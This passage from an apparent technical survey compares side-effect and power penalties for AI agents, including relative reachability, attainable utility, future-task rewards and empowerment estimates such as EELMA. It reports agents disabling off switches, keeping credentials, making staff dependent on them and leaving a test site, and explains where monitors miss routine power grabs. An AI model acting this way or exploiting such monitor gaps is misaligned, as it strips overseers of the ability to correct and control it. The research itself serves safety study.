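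In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, and most penalties with the inaction baseline lowered the score to 0. One exception was relative reachability with γ = 1 and only losses counted. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version doesn't penalize the rescue, and the agent has nothing to offset. With the stepwise baseline, no measure led to offsetting. In the box world, the choice of baseline made no difference, and only the return penalty failed.

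These results are for each penalty's best setting. For every combination, the researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden performance. Designers of a real agent usually don't have that score to help them choose a weight.

Turner and colleagues got a similar pattern by changing one part of their planning agent at a time. The agent interfered with a moving pallet under the starting-state baseline and put the rescued vase back under the inaction baseline. Their starting-state agent also disabled the off switch, whereas those of Krakovna and colleagues left it alone. The penalty weight, λ, may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues kept it at 0.67 and report that their agent would have left the switch alone with λ above 1, whereas Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight for each test.

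### Losses, gains or both

The off-switch test is the most informative about power. Under the inaction baseline, with either relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses but not when it covered any change. Krakovna and colleagues couldn't test the stepwise baseline on this task because their rollout formula assumed a deterministic world, but Turner and colleagues found that their stepwise agent also disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses.

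If the agent does nothing, the operators shut it down and it can achieve nothing further. Disabling the off switch makes it more able to pursue almost any goal, and a losses-only penalty does not count that gain. But this pattern did not hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck in place and the episode continues.

Turner and colleagues chose to count gains with this problem in mind. An agent should stay able to pursue whatever goal its designers wanted, but the designers must also stay able to correct it. An agent that hides in a factory to avoid correction loses no abilities, so only a penalty on gains can discourage it from hiding. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing any change can also hinder improvements people would welcome.

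Standard relative reachability counts only losses and therefore does not penalize a gain in power at all. The attainable utilities invented for the data job show what this can do to the agent's choice. In this table, a gains-only penalty adds up just the rises:

| Option | Losses only | Gains only | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repairs and stops | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B: keeps a credential | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
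| C: staff must ask the agent | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| D: writes a guide for staff | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Agent picks, at λ = 1 | C (total 1.50) | D (total 1.10) | A (total 0.90) |

The losses-only penalty applies only to D, and the agent picks C whatever the value of λ. Although this measure is nominally general, replacing a list of resources with it would leave the agent free to shift from listed forms of influence to unlisted ones. It would also discourage the agent from making itself replaceable.

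With the gains-only penalty, the agent picks D, as the company wants, for any λ between 0.375 and 12, so λ doesn't have to be exact. If the penalty counts any change, the agent picks D only when λ is between 0.60 and about 0.67. The numbers are invented, so the exact ranges mean little.

A gains-only penalty does not protect against destruction that adds nothing to the agent's power. Suppose a variant of Option A also deletes the customer table to free disk space. The attainable utility of reading the table falls from 0.20 to 0, and nothing else changes. The gains-only penalty is 0.10 with or without the deletion, so the agent would delete the table for any extra reward. If losses also counted, the deletion would add 0.20 to the penalty. A gains-only agent would probably also push the crate into the corner in the 2019 gridworlds, since that only removes options. It would still have a reason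 not to delete a manual if the deletion made staff depend on the agent and some auxiliary goal reflected that dependence.

Designers could also choose a middle option, such as counting losses at half weight, because the general formula in Krakovna and colleagues' paper allows any function of the change in value. D's penalty would then be 0.25 and its total 0.95, still above A's 0.90. Deleting the customer table would add 0.10 to the penalty. Neither study tested a gains-only or an unequally weighted penalty.

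### The future-tasks proposal

A later proposal, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), deals with interference more rigorously. It starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent receives an auxiliary reward for remaining able to complete a future task, which is to reach a randomly drawn goal state. As in relative reachability, a goal n steps away counts for γⁿ.

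On its own, this reward encourages the agent to keep the sushi from the customer, since a future task might involve sushi. The paper therefore defines interference exactly. The agent has an *interference incentive* if, with the task reward set to zero and only the auxiliary reward left, some policy does better than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

The smallest example has two states. By default the world moves from the first to the second and can't return, but the agent can hold it in the first, which keeps both states reachable. With γ = 0.99, the agent has a reason to hold it there unless the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the first to be the future goal.

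To remove the incentive, the designers imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. Both agents head for the future goal, and the real agent gets credit only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the credit is γ^max(n, n′). If the customer would have eaten the sushi under the baseline policy, the reference agent can never reach a goal that requires the sushi, so the real agent earns nothing for saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world, no policy earns more auxiliary reward under this rule than the baseline policy does.

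In the sushi world, the agent interfered once per episode without the reference agent and never with it. When a neural network estimated the values, the rates were 0.64 and 0.05. The network version also reduced side effects from 3 per episode to 1.04 in a three-box puzzle, where the exact method ran out of memory.

However, the proposal does little to discourage gaining power. Suppose a goal would be ten steps away by default, and the agent has gained enough control to reach it in two. The credit is γ¹⁰ whether or not the agent gained that control. In a deterministic world, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability that counts only losses. Option C would earn no extra credit and incur no penalty.

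The paper is more useful on the choice of baseline, where it rejects the stepwise version because of cases like a trip to the store. The agent must open the front door to leave, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, an open door is the default, so the agent has no reason to close it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more serious example. Once a car has accelerated, it keeps moving by default, so the stepwise penalty gives it no reason to stop for a pedestrian at a red light.

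Temporary access can work like the open door. Suppose the data-job agent has finished the repair and still holds the credential from Option B. Under the stepwise baseline, keeping it adds no penalty. Returning it lowers the three attainable utilities by 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, so if any change counts, the agent is penalized for giving up power, with a scaled penalty of 1.00/2.10, or about 0.48. Counting only gains removes that penalty but still gives the agent no reason to return the credential. The inaction baseline gives it a reason, because the penalty is 1.10 at every step while the agent holds the credential and falls to 0.10 once the agent returns it.

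But the inaction baseline also brings back the incentive to break the repaired job. Krakovna and colleagues propose preventing this with a task reward for every state in which the task remains done. For the data job, the agent would receive a reward each night the job ran. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no clear finished state, and that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also outweigh the penalty for side effects. They add that an agent that keeps receiving rewards after it finishes has a new reason to avoid being shut down, which conflicts with the measure's purpose of limiting power.

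Vika also suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward, provided such rewards are rare. The agent would then have no reason to undo the repair. But if it still held the credential when the baseline restarted, keeping the credential would become the default.

### What it means to do nothing at work

Using any inaction baseline assumes that doing nothing is a sensible point of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues question this in their first paper, using the example of a car on a winding road that crashes if the driver does nothing. An agent that spills coffee in the car incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Steering can also look like a large intervention, since it prevents the crash. In a 2020 post, Turner attributes this to the choice of inaction policy and keeps the stepwise baseline. Lindner and colleagues add that starting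 the baseline earlier doesn't always help, because an agent may take over a car that is already moving.

Software agents are often in the middle of a task that would do harm if left unfinished. Suppose an agent is halfway through installing a new version of a program on ten servers and has locked the customer table while it works. If it stops, five servers run each version and nobody can use the table. Compared with that outage, finishing the installation and reversing it both look like large changes, while damage to the table doesn't appear to be a loss for as long as the lock would have kept everyone out.

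In a conversation, doing nothing might mean sending no reply or sending a short refusal. If the agent stays silent, the user may ask a colleague or give up, and the penalty on a helpful answer depends on which of these the designers expect. It would be simpler to count only changes to files and accounts. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for when agents should refrain from acting, separates tasks that ask the agent to change its environment from tasks that only ask for information. But an agent can also gain influence through advice, for example by persuading staff to send it every change for approval, without changing any files.

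Vika stresses that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what ought to happen. For an agent at work, the default often includes what people would do next, which is hard to predict. The future-tasks paper describes a person who enters a room one time in ten and knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the person comes in, but it also should not break the vase itself if the person stays away. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but a company can't do this with real events.

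One alternative is to compare the agent with a person who takes over. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent's performance against that of an agent that always delegates to a human. For a power penalty, the baseline would be what would happen if the agent handed its next step to the engineer on call. In the middle of an installation, the engineer would presumably finish it or reverse it safely, so the baseline would no longer be an outage. The engineer would also repair the data job, so the plain repair in Option A might incur no penalty, but Option C would still incur one if the engineer left staff free to make their own changes. The designers would need to predict accurately what the engineer would do, and they may not be able to for unfamiliar work.

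## Empowerment: measuring control in bits

Relative reachability and AUP both need a baseline, and AUP also needs a set of auxiliary goals, but *empowerment* needs neither. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of actions in a given state could affect what comes next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment* as something for animals and artificial systems to seek, not as a penalty. They asked whether one quantity could cover the value of sugar to a bacterium, social status to a chimpanzee and money to a person, and answered that each gives its holder more options. Designers who keep adding entries to a list of penalized resources could use the same kind of quantity.

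### Mutual information and channel capacity

The definition comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. A sender transmits a signal X, and a receiver gets a signal Y, which noise may have altered. The *mutual information* between them is the average number of bits that Y carries about X:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]

Here p(x) is how often the sender transmits x, p(y|x) is the probability that the receiver gets y when the sender transmits x, and p(y) is how often the receiver gets y overall. The sum runs over all pairs of x and y. If the sender's choice doesn't affect what the receiver gets, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and Y carries no information about X.

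For an agent, the action is the signal sent and the later state is the signal received. Suppose the data-job agent sets the nightly report to format 1 or format 2 each evening, and staff sometimes switch it before morning. This table gives the mutual information between the agent's choice and the format in the morning:

| How often the agent picks format 1 | Staff never switch it | Staff switch it one night in ten |
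|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the 0.53-bit case, the agent's choice survives with probability 0.9 and each format appears on half of all mornings, so the sum is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.76 − 0.23. In the bottom row, the agent still sets the format every evening, but anyone who knows its habit learns nothing about its choice from the morning's report.

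*Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing signals can produce. In this example, the top row shows the capacity. Klyubin and colleagues explain that capacity, unlike mutual information, depends only on the channel and not on how the sender behaves. Here, capacity depends on the staff's habits, not the agent's.

### From capacity to empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent that is free to perform any sequence of n actions. They ask how much information about that sequence could show up in the agent's sensors at the end. Later researchers often use the state of the world in place of the sensor reading, which gives

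Empowermentₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the n actions, starting from state s. Empowerment is zero if the agent's actions don't affect the result.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results an agent's actions can produce. On an open grid, an agent that can stay put or move one square in any of four directions can reach 5 squares in one step and 13 in two, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits for one step and 3.70 bits for two. In a corner, it can reach only 3 squares in one step and 6 in two, which gives 1.58 and 2.58 bits.

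When actions have uncertain results, researchers calculate empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes step by step. The algorithm starts by treating all action sequences as equally likely. It then compares the results of each sequence with the average over all sequences, raises the probability of sequences with distinctive results, and repeats until the mutual information stops changing. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. Six actions over three steps make 216 sequences, but over ten steps they make about 60 million, so exact calculation is practical only in small worlds.

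Taking the maximum keeps many harmless options from hiding an important one. In an example by Jung and colleagues, an agent has 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. If the agent picked all of them equally often, the mutual information would be about 0.08 bits. But its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could take the other action half the time.

Jung and colleagues also computed three-step empowerment for a taxi on a five-by-five grid. Empowerment was high in the center and low in the corners. It also rose within two squares of a waiting passenger. Nobody had specified that passengers mattered, but picking one up gave the taxi new ways to affect its world.

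Empowerment also does well on the data job, at least with invented numbers. Suppose that after the plain repair in Option A, staff switch the report format one night in ten, so the agent has 0.53 bits of control over it. In Option C, nobody can switch it without the agent's agreement, so the agent has 1 bit. In Option D, staff who have read the guide switch it one night in five, so the agent has 0.28 bits. If the designers subtract these figures from the task rewards at λ = 1, D scores highest at 0.92, followed by C at 0.50 and A at 0.47.

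The agent therefore writes the guide, which it did not do under AUP with all three auxiliary goals. The tangled repair that only the agent understands would also score near 1 bit, because staff would not change the format. The formula has no term for permission or tangled code.

### Objections to penalizing empowerment

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed penalizing empowerment, but explained in the same passage why the idea would not quite work as it stood. They still thought it was promising that a simple formula captured such a general notion of influence.

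Their main objection is that empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control the world, not how much difference it makes. An agent that can cut the power to a million houses by pressing a button gets one bit of empowerment from that button, the same as it gets from choosing between two report formats. Each choice has two possible outcomes, and the measure doesn't depend on how different those outcomes are. A thermostat with 1,024 settings would count for ten bits, ten times as much as the button.

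*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that empowerment and useful control can differ widely. In its example, a person has four possible goals, and a robot decides which controls respond. In one arrangement, the person can flip seven switches that don't affect any of the goals. In the other, the switches are frozen and the person can achieve whichever goal they have. Over three steps, the person's empowerment is 9 bits in the first arrangement and about 3.7 bits in the second, and adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

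A penalty on an agent's own empowerment would have the same fault. The agent could lower its score by giving up many trivial choices while keeping one that mattered enormously. Adjusting λ to fix this would be hard, because λ scales both kinds of choice equally.

Empowerment can also be far too high. Amodei and colleagues point out that if someone in the environment writes down everything the agent does, the agent's empowerment is at its maximum even if the agent has little impact. The notes are part of the state, so every sequence of actions leads to a different state.

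Software agents are normally in this situation, because servers log their commands and their own transcripts record them too. If the designers computed empowerment over the full state, all four repairs of the data job could get the same penalty, and the agent would have a reason to switch off the logging. The designers could leave logs and transcripts out of the state, but they would then be choosing by hand which parts of the world the measure includes.

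The third objection in the 2016 paper is that the penalty can reward destruction. An agent standing next to a vase can break it or leave it whole, and that choice gives it one bit of empowerment. Breaking the vase removes the choice, so an agent penalized for its empowerment at every step may do best by smashing the vase early. Similarly, the data-job agent might delete the customer table to remove its own option of altering it.

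This problem is easier to fix than the other two, because it comes from penalizing the level of empowerment. If the designers penalize only gains in empowerment, or any change in it, the agent no longer benefits from smashing the vase. But both versions again require a baseline.

Turner and colleagues rejected empowerment in their 2019 paper on AUP because it is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". They did not elaborate. Suppose, for example, that an agent can turn each of eight servers on or off. If each action switches at most one server, nine results are possible after one step, and one-step empowerment is 3.17 bits. If one action saves a configuration file that sets all eight servers, 256 results are possible, and one-step empowerment is 8 bits, even though the agent controls the same servers.

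Over eight steps, both versions come to 8 bits, so a longer horizon helps in this case. But it requires much more computation, and Turner and colleagues object in their paper on POWER that the choice of horizon is arbitrary. The encoding matters a great deal for a language-model agent, because a single action may be one short command or a script of a thousand lines.

Krakovna and colleagues found another gap when they considered penalizing a fall in empowerment to prevent side effects. If the agent replaces the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase, it can no longer reach some states but can now reach others. Its empowerment could therefore stay the same, and the penalty would miss the change.

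Displacement can also happen within a general measure such as empowerment. Suppose the agent gives up a choice among four report colors and gains the choice of which of four employees can edit the payroll. Its empowerment is two bits before and after the trade, so the penalty is zero whether it counts losses, gains or both. Relative reachability would at least register the lost colors, and AUP would register the new control over the payroll if some auxiliary goal depended on it.

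### Maximal and effective empowerment

The maximum in the definition refers to what an agent could do, which may be very different from what it does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, stress that the way of choosing actions that achieves the capacity differs from the way an empowerment-seeking agent actually chooses its actions.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, took a different approach. They wanted to train assistants that increase people's empowerment, and could observe only what people and assistants actually did. They therefore computed the mutual information under the policies being followed and called the result *effective empowerment*. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, apply the idea to agents that work in text, using an average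 over the states an agent visits:

Effective empowerment(π) = E[I(A; S⁺ | s)]

Here A is the agent's next action, drawn from its policy π, and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead S⁺ is likely to be.

If both versions use the same horizon and outcomes, effective empowerment can't exceed maximal empowerment, because the agent's actual behavior is one of the possibilities that the maximum covers. Song and colleagues compared the two in a small grid with movable boxes and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. As they added boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell relative to the maximum, and their average reward fell too. A large gap can therefore mean that an agent is bad at using its options, but it can also mean that the agent always chooses the same option.

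### Why a fixed policy scores zero

The second possibility follows from the definition. Suppose the policy takes action a* every time the agent is in state s. The overall probability of a later state s⁺ is an average over the actions the agent might take:

p(s⁺|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) p(s⁺|s, a) = p(s⁺|s, a*)

Only a* contributes, because its probability is 1. The fraction inside the logarithm is then p(s⁺|s, a*) / p(s⁺|s) = 1, and the mutual information is zero. If the agent behaves this way in every state it visits, its effective empowerment is zero. The result is the same whether a* saves a file or seizes the company's network, and however much power the agent already holds.

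Compare an agent that chooses at random between two harmless file names with one that takes control of a server. The figures in this table assume that the later state reveals which action the agent took:

| Behavior | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|
| Picks one of two file names at random | 1 bit |
| Takes control of the server half the time | 1 bit |
| Takes control 90% of the time | 0.47 bits |
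| Takes control 99% of the time | 0.08 bits |
| Always takes control | 0 bits |

Above 50%, the number falls as the takeover becomes more reliable. Maximal empowerment would normally rise after the takeover, because the agent could then run many more commands with different results, even if it never ran them.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a person who pursues a given goal without randomness. They write that the quantity measures variation in the actions, "not the actions themselves". This conclusion depends on the goal being given. If an agent does different things for different users and the state leaves out their requests, its actions vary in a way the state doesn't explain, and its effective empowerment can be above zero. If the state includes the requests, as the text of a conversation does, a fixed policy again scores zero.

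This makes effective empowerment unsuitable as a penalty. In a finite world that the agent can fully observe, at least one of the policies with the highest expected task reward always takes the same action in a given state. That policy incurs no penalty, and no other policy can beat it because the penalty is never negative. So whatever the value of λ, an agent that always picks Option C keeps its full score of 1.5. The penalty would discourage only randomness, including the experimentation an agent needs in order to learn.

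The problem is less serious when people use the number only to monitor an agent, because nobody then trains the agent to lower it. Language-model agents also usually choose their words with some randomness, so their behavior varies between runs. In a web-browsing test by Song and colleagues, entering a valid login scored higher than entering an invalid one, although nobody had marked logins as important.

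Even so, the score for an action compares its results with what usually happens when the agent is in that state. If the agent had entered the same valid login in every run, the login would have scored zero. Such a monitor is therefore better at finding occasional seizures of power than routine ones. An auditor could partly correct for this by pooling the agent's records with those of other agents that behave differently in the same situations.

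A penalty needs to use maximal empowerment, because following a fixed policy doesn't reduce it to zero. But maximal empowerment depends on actions the agent may never have taken, so it can't be calculated from records of the agent's behavior alone.

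## Estimating the measures for agents that work in text and software

Like maximal empowerment, reachability and attainable utility depend on things an agent could do but may never have done. Reachability assumes the best route to each state, and attainable utility assumes the best policy for each auxiliary goal. In a small gridworld, a computer can try every possibility and calculate exact values. For agents that work in text and software, researchers have to estimate these values, and each method so far either covers only part of the definition or measures something else.

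### What gets in the way

Relative reachability averages over every possible state. A settings file with 40 on/off options has about a trillion states, and the number of possible texts has no upper limit, so there is no complete list of states to average over.

The same state can also appear in many wordings. "The job failed at 2 a.m." and "last night's job did not finish" may describe the same state, but a program that counts how often each text occurs treats them as two states. If every text in the records is unique, each recorded state has exactly one recorded action. The records then look like those of an agent that never varies its behavior, and the estimated effective empowerment is zero whatever the agent controls.

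Designers also lack a complete simulator of the agent's environment. The planning agent that avoided every side effect in the 2019 gridworld study had a perfect model of its level. A company can often make a test copy of its software, but it can't copy its staff. Option C in the data job gives the agent power by making staff ask it for every later change, so a test copy of the software alone wouldn't show that effect.

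AUP also needs a good policy for every auxiliary goal. To estimate how well an agent could change the payroll, designers have to train a system to change it as effectively as possible. This produces a system that is very good at changing payrolls, unless the training goes badly, in which case the designers underestimate what the agent could achieve.

Finally, some effects don't appear in the agent's records. If staff get used to asking the agent before they change anything, the evidence may be in a meeting or an email between two employees. An estimate based on the agent's transcripts leaves that evidence out.

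### A single random goal in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made an early attempt to use AUP in a world with too many states to list. They trained agents in SafeLife, a video game with billions of states, to build gray patterns or remove red cells on a large grid. Cells live or die according to how many living neighbors they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The levels also contain green patterns, which the task reward ignores and a careless agent destroys. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of a level with how they would have looked if the agent had never acted.

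The 2019 study assigned a random reward to every state. In SafeLife, an agent would need far too much experience to learn goals like that, so Turner and colleagues built one simpler goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used the recorded screens to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then approximately reconstructs it. Theirs compressed each screen to a single number, which they used as the auxiliary reward without choosing what it represented.

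A second network then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its real task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This table compares the results with those of an agent trained in the same way without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
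|---|---|---|
| Build gray patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build gray patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build gray patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The researchers also tried a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. It limited side effects well in the first three tasks, where little changes unless the agent acts, but the agent earned less reward there than with AUP. In the fourth task, the agent usually earned no reward and wandered around the level.

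These are good results for a goal that nobody designed, and the extra computation was modest, with each trial taking 8 hours on a graphics processor instead of 6. Turner and colleagues suggest that one goal is enough because destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve. But they could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than one, even though more goals had helped in the small gridworlds. The agent's behavior was also sensitive to the penalty weight, λ. It became more cautious when λ rose to 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

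The main results come from levels the agents had trained on. When every episode took place in a new level, side effects increased, but agents trained with AUP still caused fewer than agents trained without a penalty in every configuration the researchers tried.

One could try the same recipe on text by compressing each observation to a number and using it as the auxiliary reward. But the 100,000 random actions that are harmless in a game would be unacceptable on a company's servers. In a test copy of the servers, most random commands would produce error messages, so the number might mainly reflect which error appeared. Even with better data, the number would probably reflect whatever varies most between texts, such as their length or topic, which might not depend on who controls the payroll.

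SafeLife also has no people in it, so the study tests damage and not influence. One of its mathematical results does bear on influence, however. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can always get from either of two states to the other within k steps, its attainable utility for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

With the study's discount factor of 0.97, the limit is 1 for states one step apart, while attainable utility can be as high as 33. AUP therefore lets an agent push crates around freely if it can push them back. But it would also penalize only slightly any influence that the agent could take up or drop in a single step, because an agent without that influence is only one step away from having it.

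### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

Song and colleagues developed EELMA, a method for estimating effective empowerment, which is how much information an agent's actions give about later states under the policy it actually follows. EELMA needs no simulator or list of states. The researchers run the agent many times and save everything it reads and does. From these runs they draw sets of three texts: what the agent read, what it did, and what it read a random number of steps later.

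A pretrained language model turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings should lie close together. A small trainable network then shortens each embedding to 32 numbers. This handles different wordings if two descriptions of the same state get nearly the same embedding.

Next, the researchers train two predictors by a contrastive method, which means that each learns to pick the right answer out of a group. One predictor receives the current observation and the action. It has to find the observation that really came later among 256 candidates, most of them from other runs. The other predictor has the same job but doesn't see the action. With o for the current observation, a for the action and o⁺ for the later observation, their scores approach

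Score with the action ≈ log₂ [p(o⁺|o, a) / p(o⁺)]

Score without the action ≈ log₂ [p(o⁺|o) / p(o⁺)]

Subtracting the second from the first leaves log₂ [p(o⁺|o, a) / p(o⁺|o)], which is the quantity inside the definition of effective empowerment. The estimate is the average of this quantity over all recorded steps. The subtraction also cancels p(o⁺), the overall frequency of a text, which nobody could measure directly.

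In the nightly report from the data job, the agent picks each of two formats half the time, and staff switch the format one night in ten. If reports in format 1 make up 1% of all the texts in the records, then on a night when the agent chooses format 1 and staff don't switch it, the score with the action is log₂(0.9/0.01), or 6.49 bits. The score without the action is log₂(0.5/0.01), or 5.64 bits, so the choice contributed 0.85 bits. Nights when staff switch the format give a negative difference, and the average over all nights is 0.53 bits, the same as the exact calculation.

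In practice, each score also contains an error that depends on the observation and the action. The two errors cancel completely only if training is perfect and the number of candidates is unlimited.

### How accurate the estimates are

Song and colleagues checked EELMA's estimates on text versions of two puzzles small enough for direct calculation. In one, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid with boxes, and in the other it solved the Tower of Hanoi with four disks. The rank correlation between the estimated and calculated values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 would mean that both put the states in the same order.

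A language model then paraphrased every description. In the grid, direct counting had a typical error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA. Direct counting's estimate of average empowerment fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011, as one would expect if it treated each paraphrase as a new state.

The results for the Tower of Hanoi are harder to interpret. In the main comparison, EELMA's typical error on paraphrased text is 0.127 bits, slightly lower than on the original format. But in an appendix, its average estimate falls from 0.223 bits to 0.025 bits after paraphrasing, when the true value is 0.295 bits. The embedding may lose details such as which disk is on which rod. An agent's access to a server can depend on a similarly small detail in a long configuration file.

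The researchers also gave a language model the definition of empowerment and a summary of the data, and asked it to score each state. Its scores were 10 to 25 times too high. The comparison was rather unfair, because the prompt defined maximal empowerment and asked for a score between 0 and 10, while the correct answers were effective empowerment in bits and averaged well below 1. Still, the result doesn't support asking a model how much power an agent has.

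EELMA's computing demands are low enough for practical use. Training took about four hours on one processor, and for web browsing it added about 5% to the cost of running the agents. Estimates settled after about half of the data.

For realistic tasks, the exact empowerment is unknown, so Song and colleagues tested whether agents with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward. In WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, they compared four models released in 2024 and 2025. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three kinds of site. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Over all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39.

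In τ-bench, a customer-service test where agents call software tools, estimated empowerment on airline tasks rose with model size from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and reward rose too. On retail tasks, estimated empowerment fell as model size increased. All three models failed at least 93% of the retail tasks, and the smaller ones invented invalid tool calls that produced many different error messages. EELMA counted this variety as control over the environment.

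One model also scored high on the Reddit tasks while mostly failing them. In about 40% of its runs, it left the test copy of the site for outside pages such as the real Reddit, so its actions led to more varied later text. The high score is an error if EELMA is used to test ability, but it might be useful for monitoring power, since an auditor should want to know when an agent leaves its test environment. The invalid tool calls are a problem for both uses, because EELMA measures differences between texts, and an agent can produce very different texts without affecting anything that matters.

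### The login case

In the experiment closest to measuring power, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the administration pages of a test shop, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, which could remember one earlier step, logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Averaged by run, typing a valid username or password scored 0.268 bits and typing an invalid one scored −0.094.

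True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure shows an average error of at least 0.094 bits. The difference between valid and invalid entries was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, partly because the agent typed an invalid username only 22 times.

This is evidence that a general measure can find an important gain in access without a list. Nobody had given EELMA a category for logins, and the task reward did not include them. An auditor with thousands of transcripts could use such scores to choose which steps to read first.

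But the login was legitimate. The task required it, and the agent's instructions gave the address of the page with the passwords. If the agent had stolen the same password, it could have opened the same pages afterwards, and the score would presumably have been similar. EELMA can detect that an agent has gained access, but not whether the access was authorized. If designers subtracted the score from the reward, they would penalize the agent for a login that its task required.

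In the data job, the method could miss a credential that the agent keeps but doesn't use, as it might in Option B, because nothing the agent reads afterwards changes until it logs in. The method would detect Option C only if the transcripts ran long enough to include staff asking for permission. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment does not capture "indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions, and actions".

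EELMA would also be difficult to use in training, because its predictors learn from the behavior of one policy. Once training changes that policy, researchers need new runs and new predictors.

### Estimating what an agent could do

A penalty has to use maximal empowerment, because effective empowerment is zero for any policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Maximal empowerment is much harder to estimate. The simplest definition uses fixed sequences of actions, but real agents react to what they see, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version in which each action may depend on everything the agent has observed so far. With six actions, there are 216 fixed sequences of three steps. If each step can have two visible results, there are 279,936 three-step plans that depend on those results.

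*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids searching through all the plans by training an agent to perform various *skills*. The agent receives a random code and learns to behave differently for each one. A second network is trained to identify the code from where the agent started and where it was some time later. If its predictions are usually correct, the skills have distinguishable results. An agent that can reliably produce eight distinguishable results from a state has at least 3 bits of empowerment there. A separate policy then learns to seek states from which many skills work.

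The researchers tested this in Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions in which each observation consists of 1,345 numbers. During a billion steps of training, with estimated empowerment as its only reward, the agent learned to gather materials, make tools and avoid or kill enemies. Early in training it also built shelters. It typically unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements.

This is encouraging for the idea behind general measures. The agent acquired wood and tools because they let it do more, without being given a list of valuable resources. A measure that rises when an agent gathers resources could, in principle, be used to penalize gathering them.

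But the researchers had to choose which parts of the world counted. In Crafter, they measured the agent's control over its inventory alone. They explain that an agent could otherwise score well by disturbing "controllable but meaningless variables", or learn unwanted skills such as lowering its own health. The choice greatly changed behavior in another test, where a simulated ant shared an arena with a ball. The ant went to the middle of the arena when all 42 variables counted, but went to the ball when only the ball's position counted.

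Designers in a company would face the same choice as with server logs. If they left out staff permissions, the measure would miss Option C. Their list would still be hand-picked, but it would name things that can change rather than resources, so it could cover more with fewer entries.

Another problem with using this method as a penalty is that it gives only a lower bound on empowerment, because the agent may be able to do things it hasn't learned as skills. Designers of a penalty would prefer an upper bound. A lower bound is safe when researchers want an agent to gain empowerment, since the agent has at least as many options as the estimate implies. In a penalty, an estimate that is too low means the agent is penalized too little. This happens wherever the learned skills don't exploit the agent's position, which is likely with a new, unlisted form of influence.

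The amount of practice required is also a serious obstacle. An agent can take a billion steps in a fast game, but not in a realistic copy of an office. And practicing every skill available from a powerful position trains the agent to use that position.

### Using a language model to write the simulator

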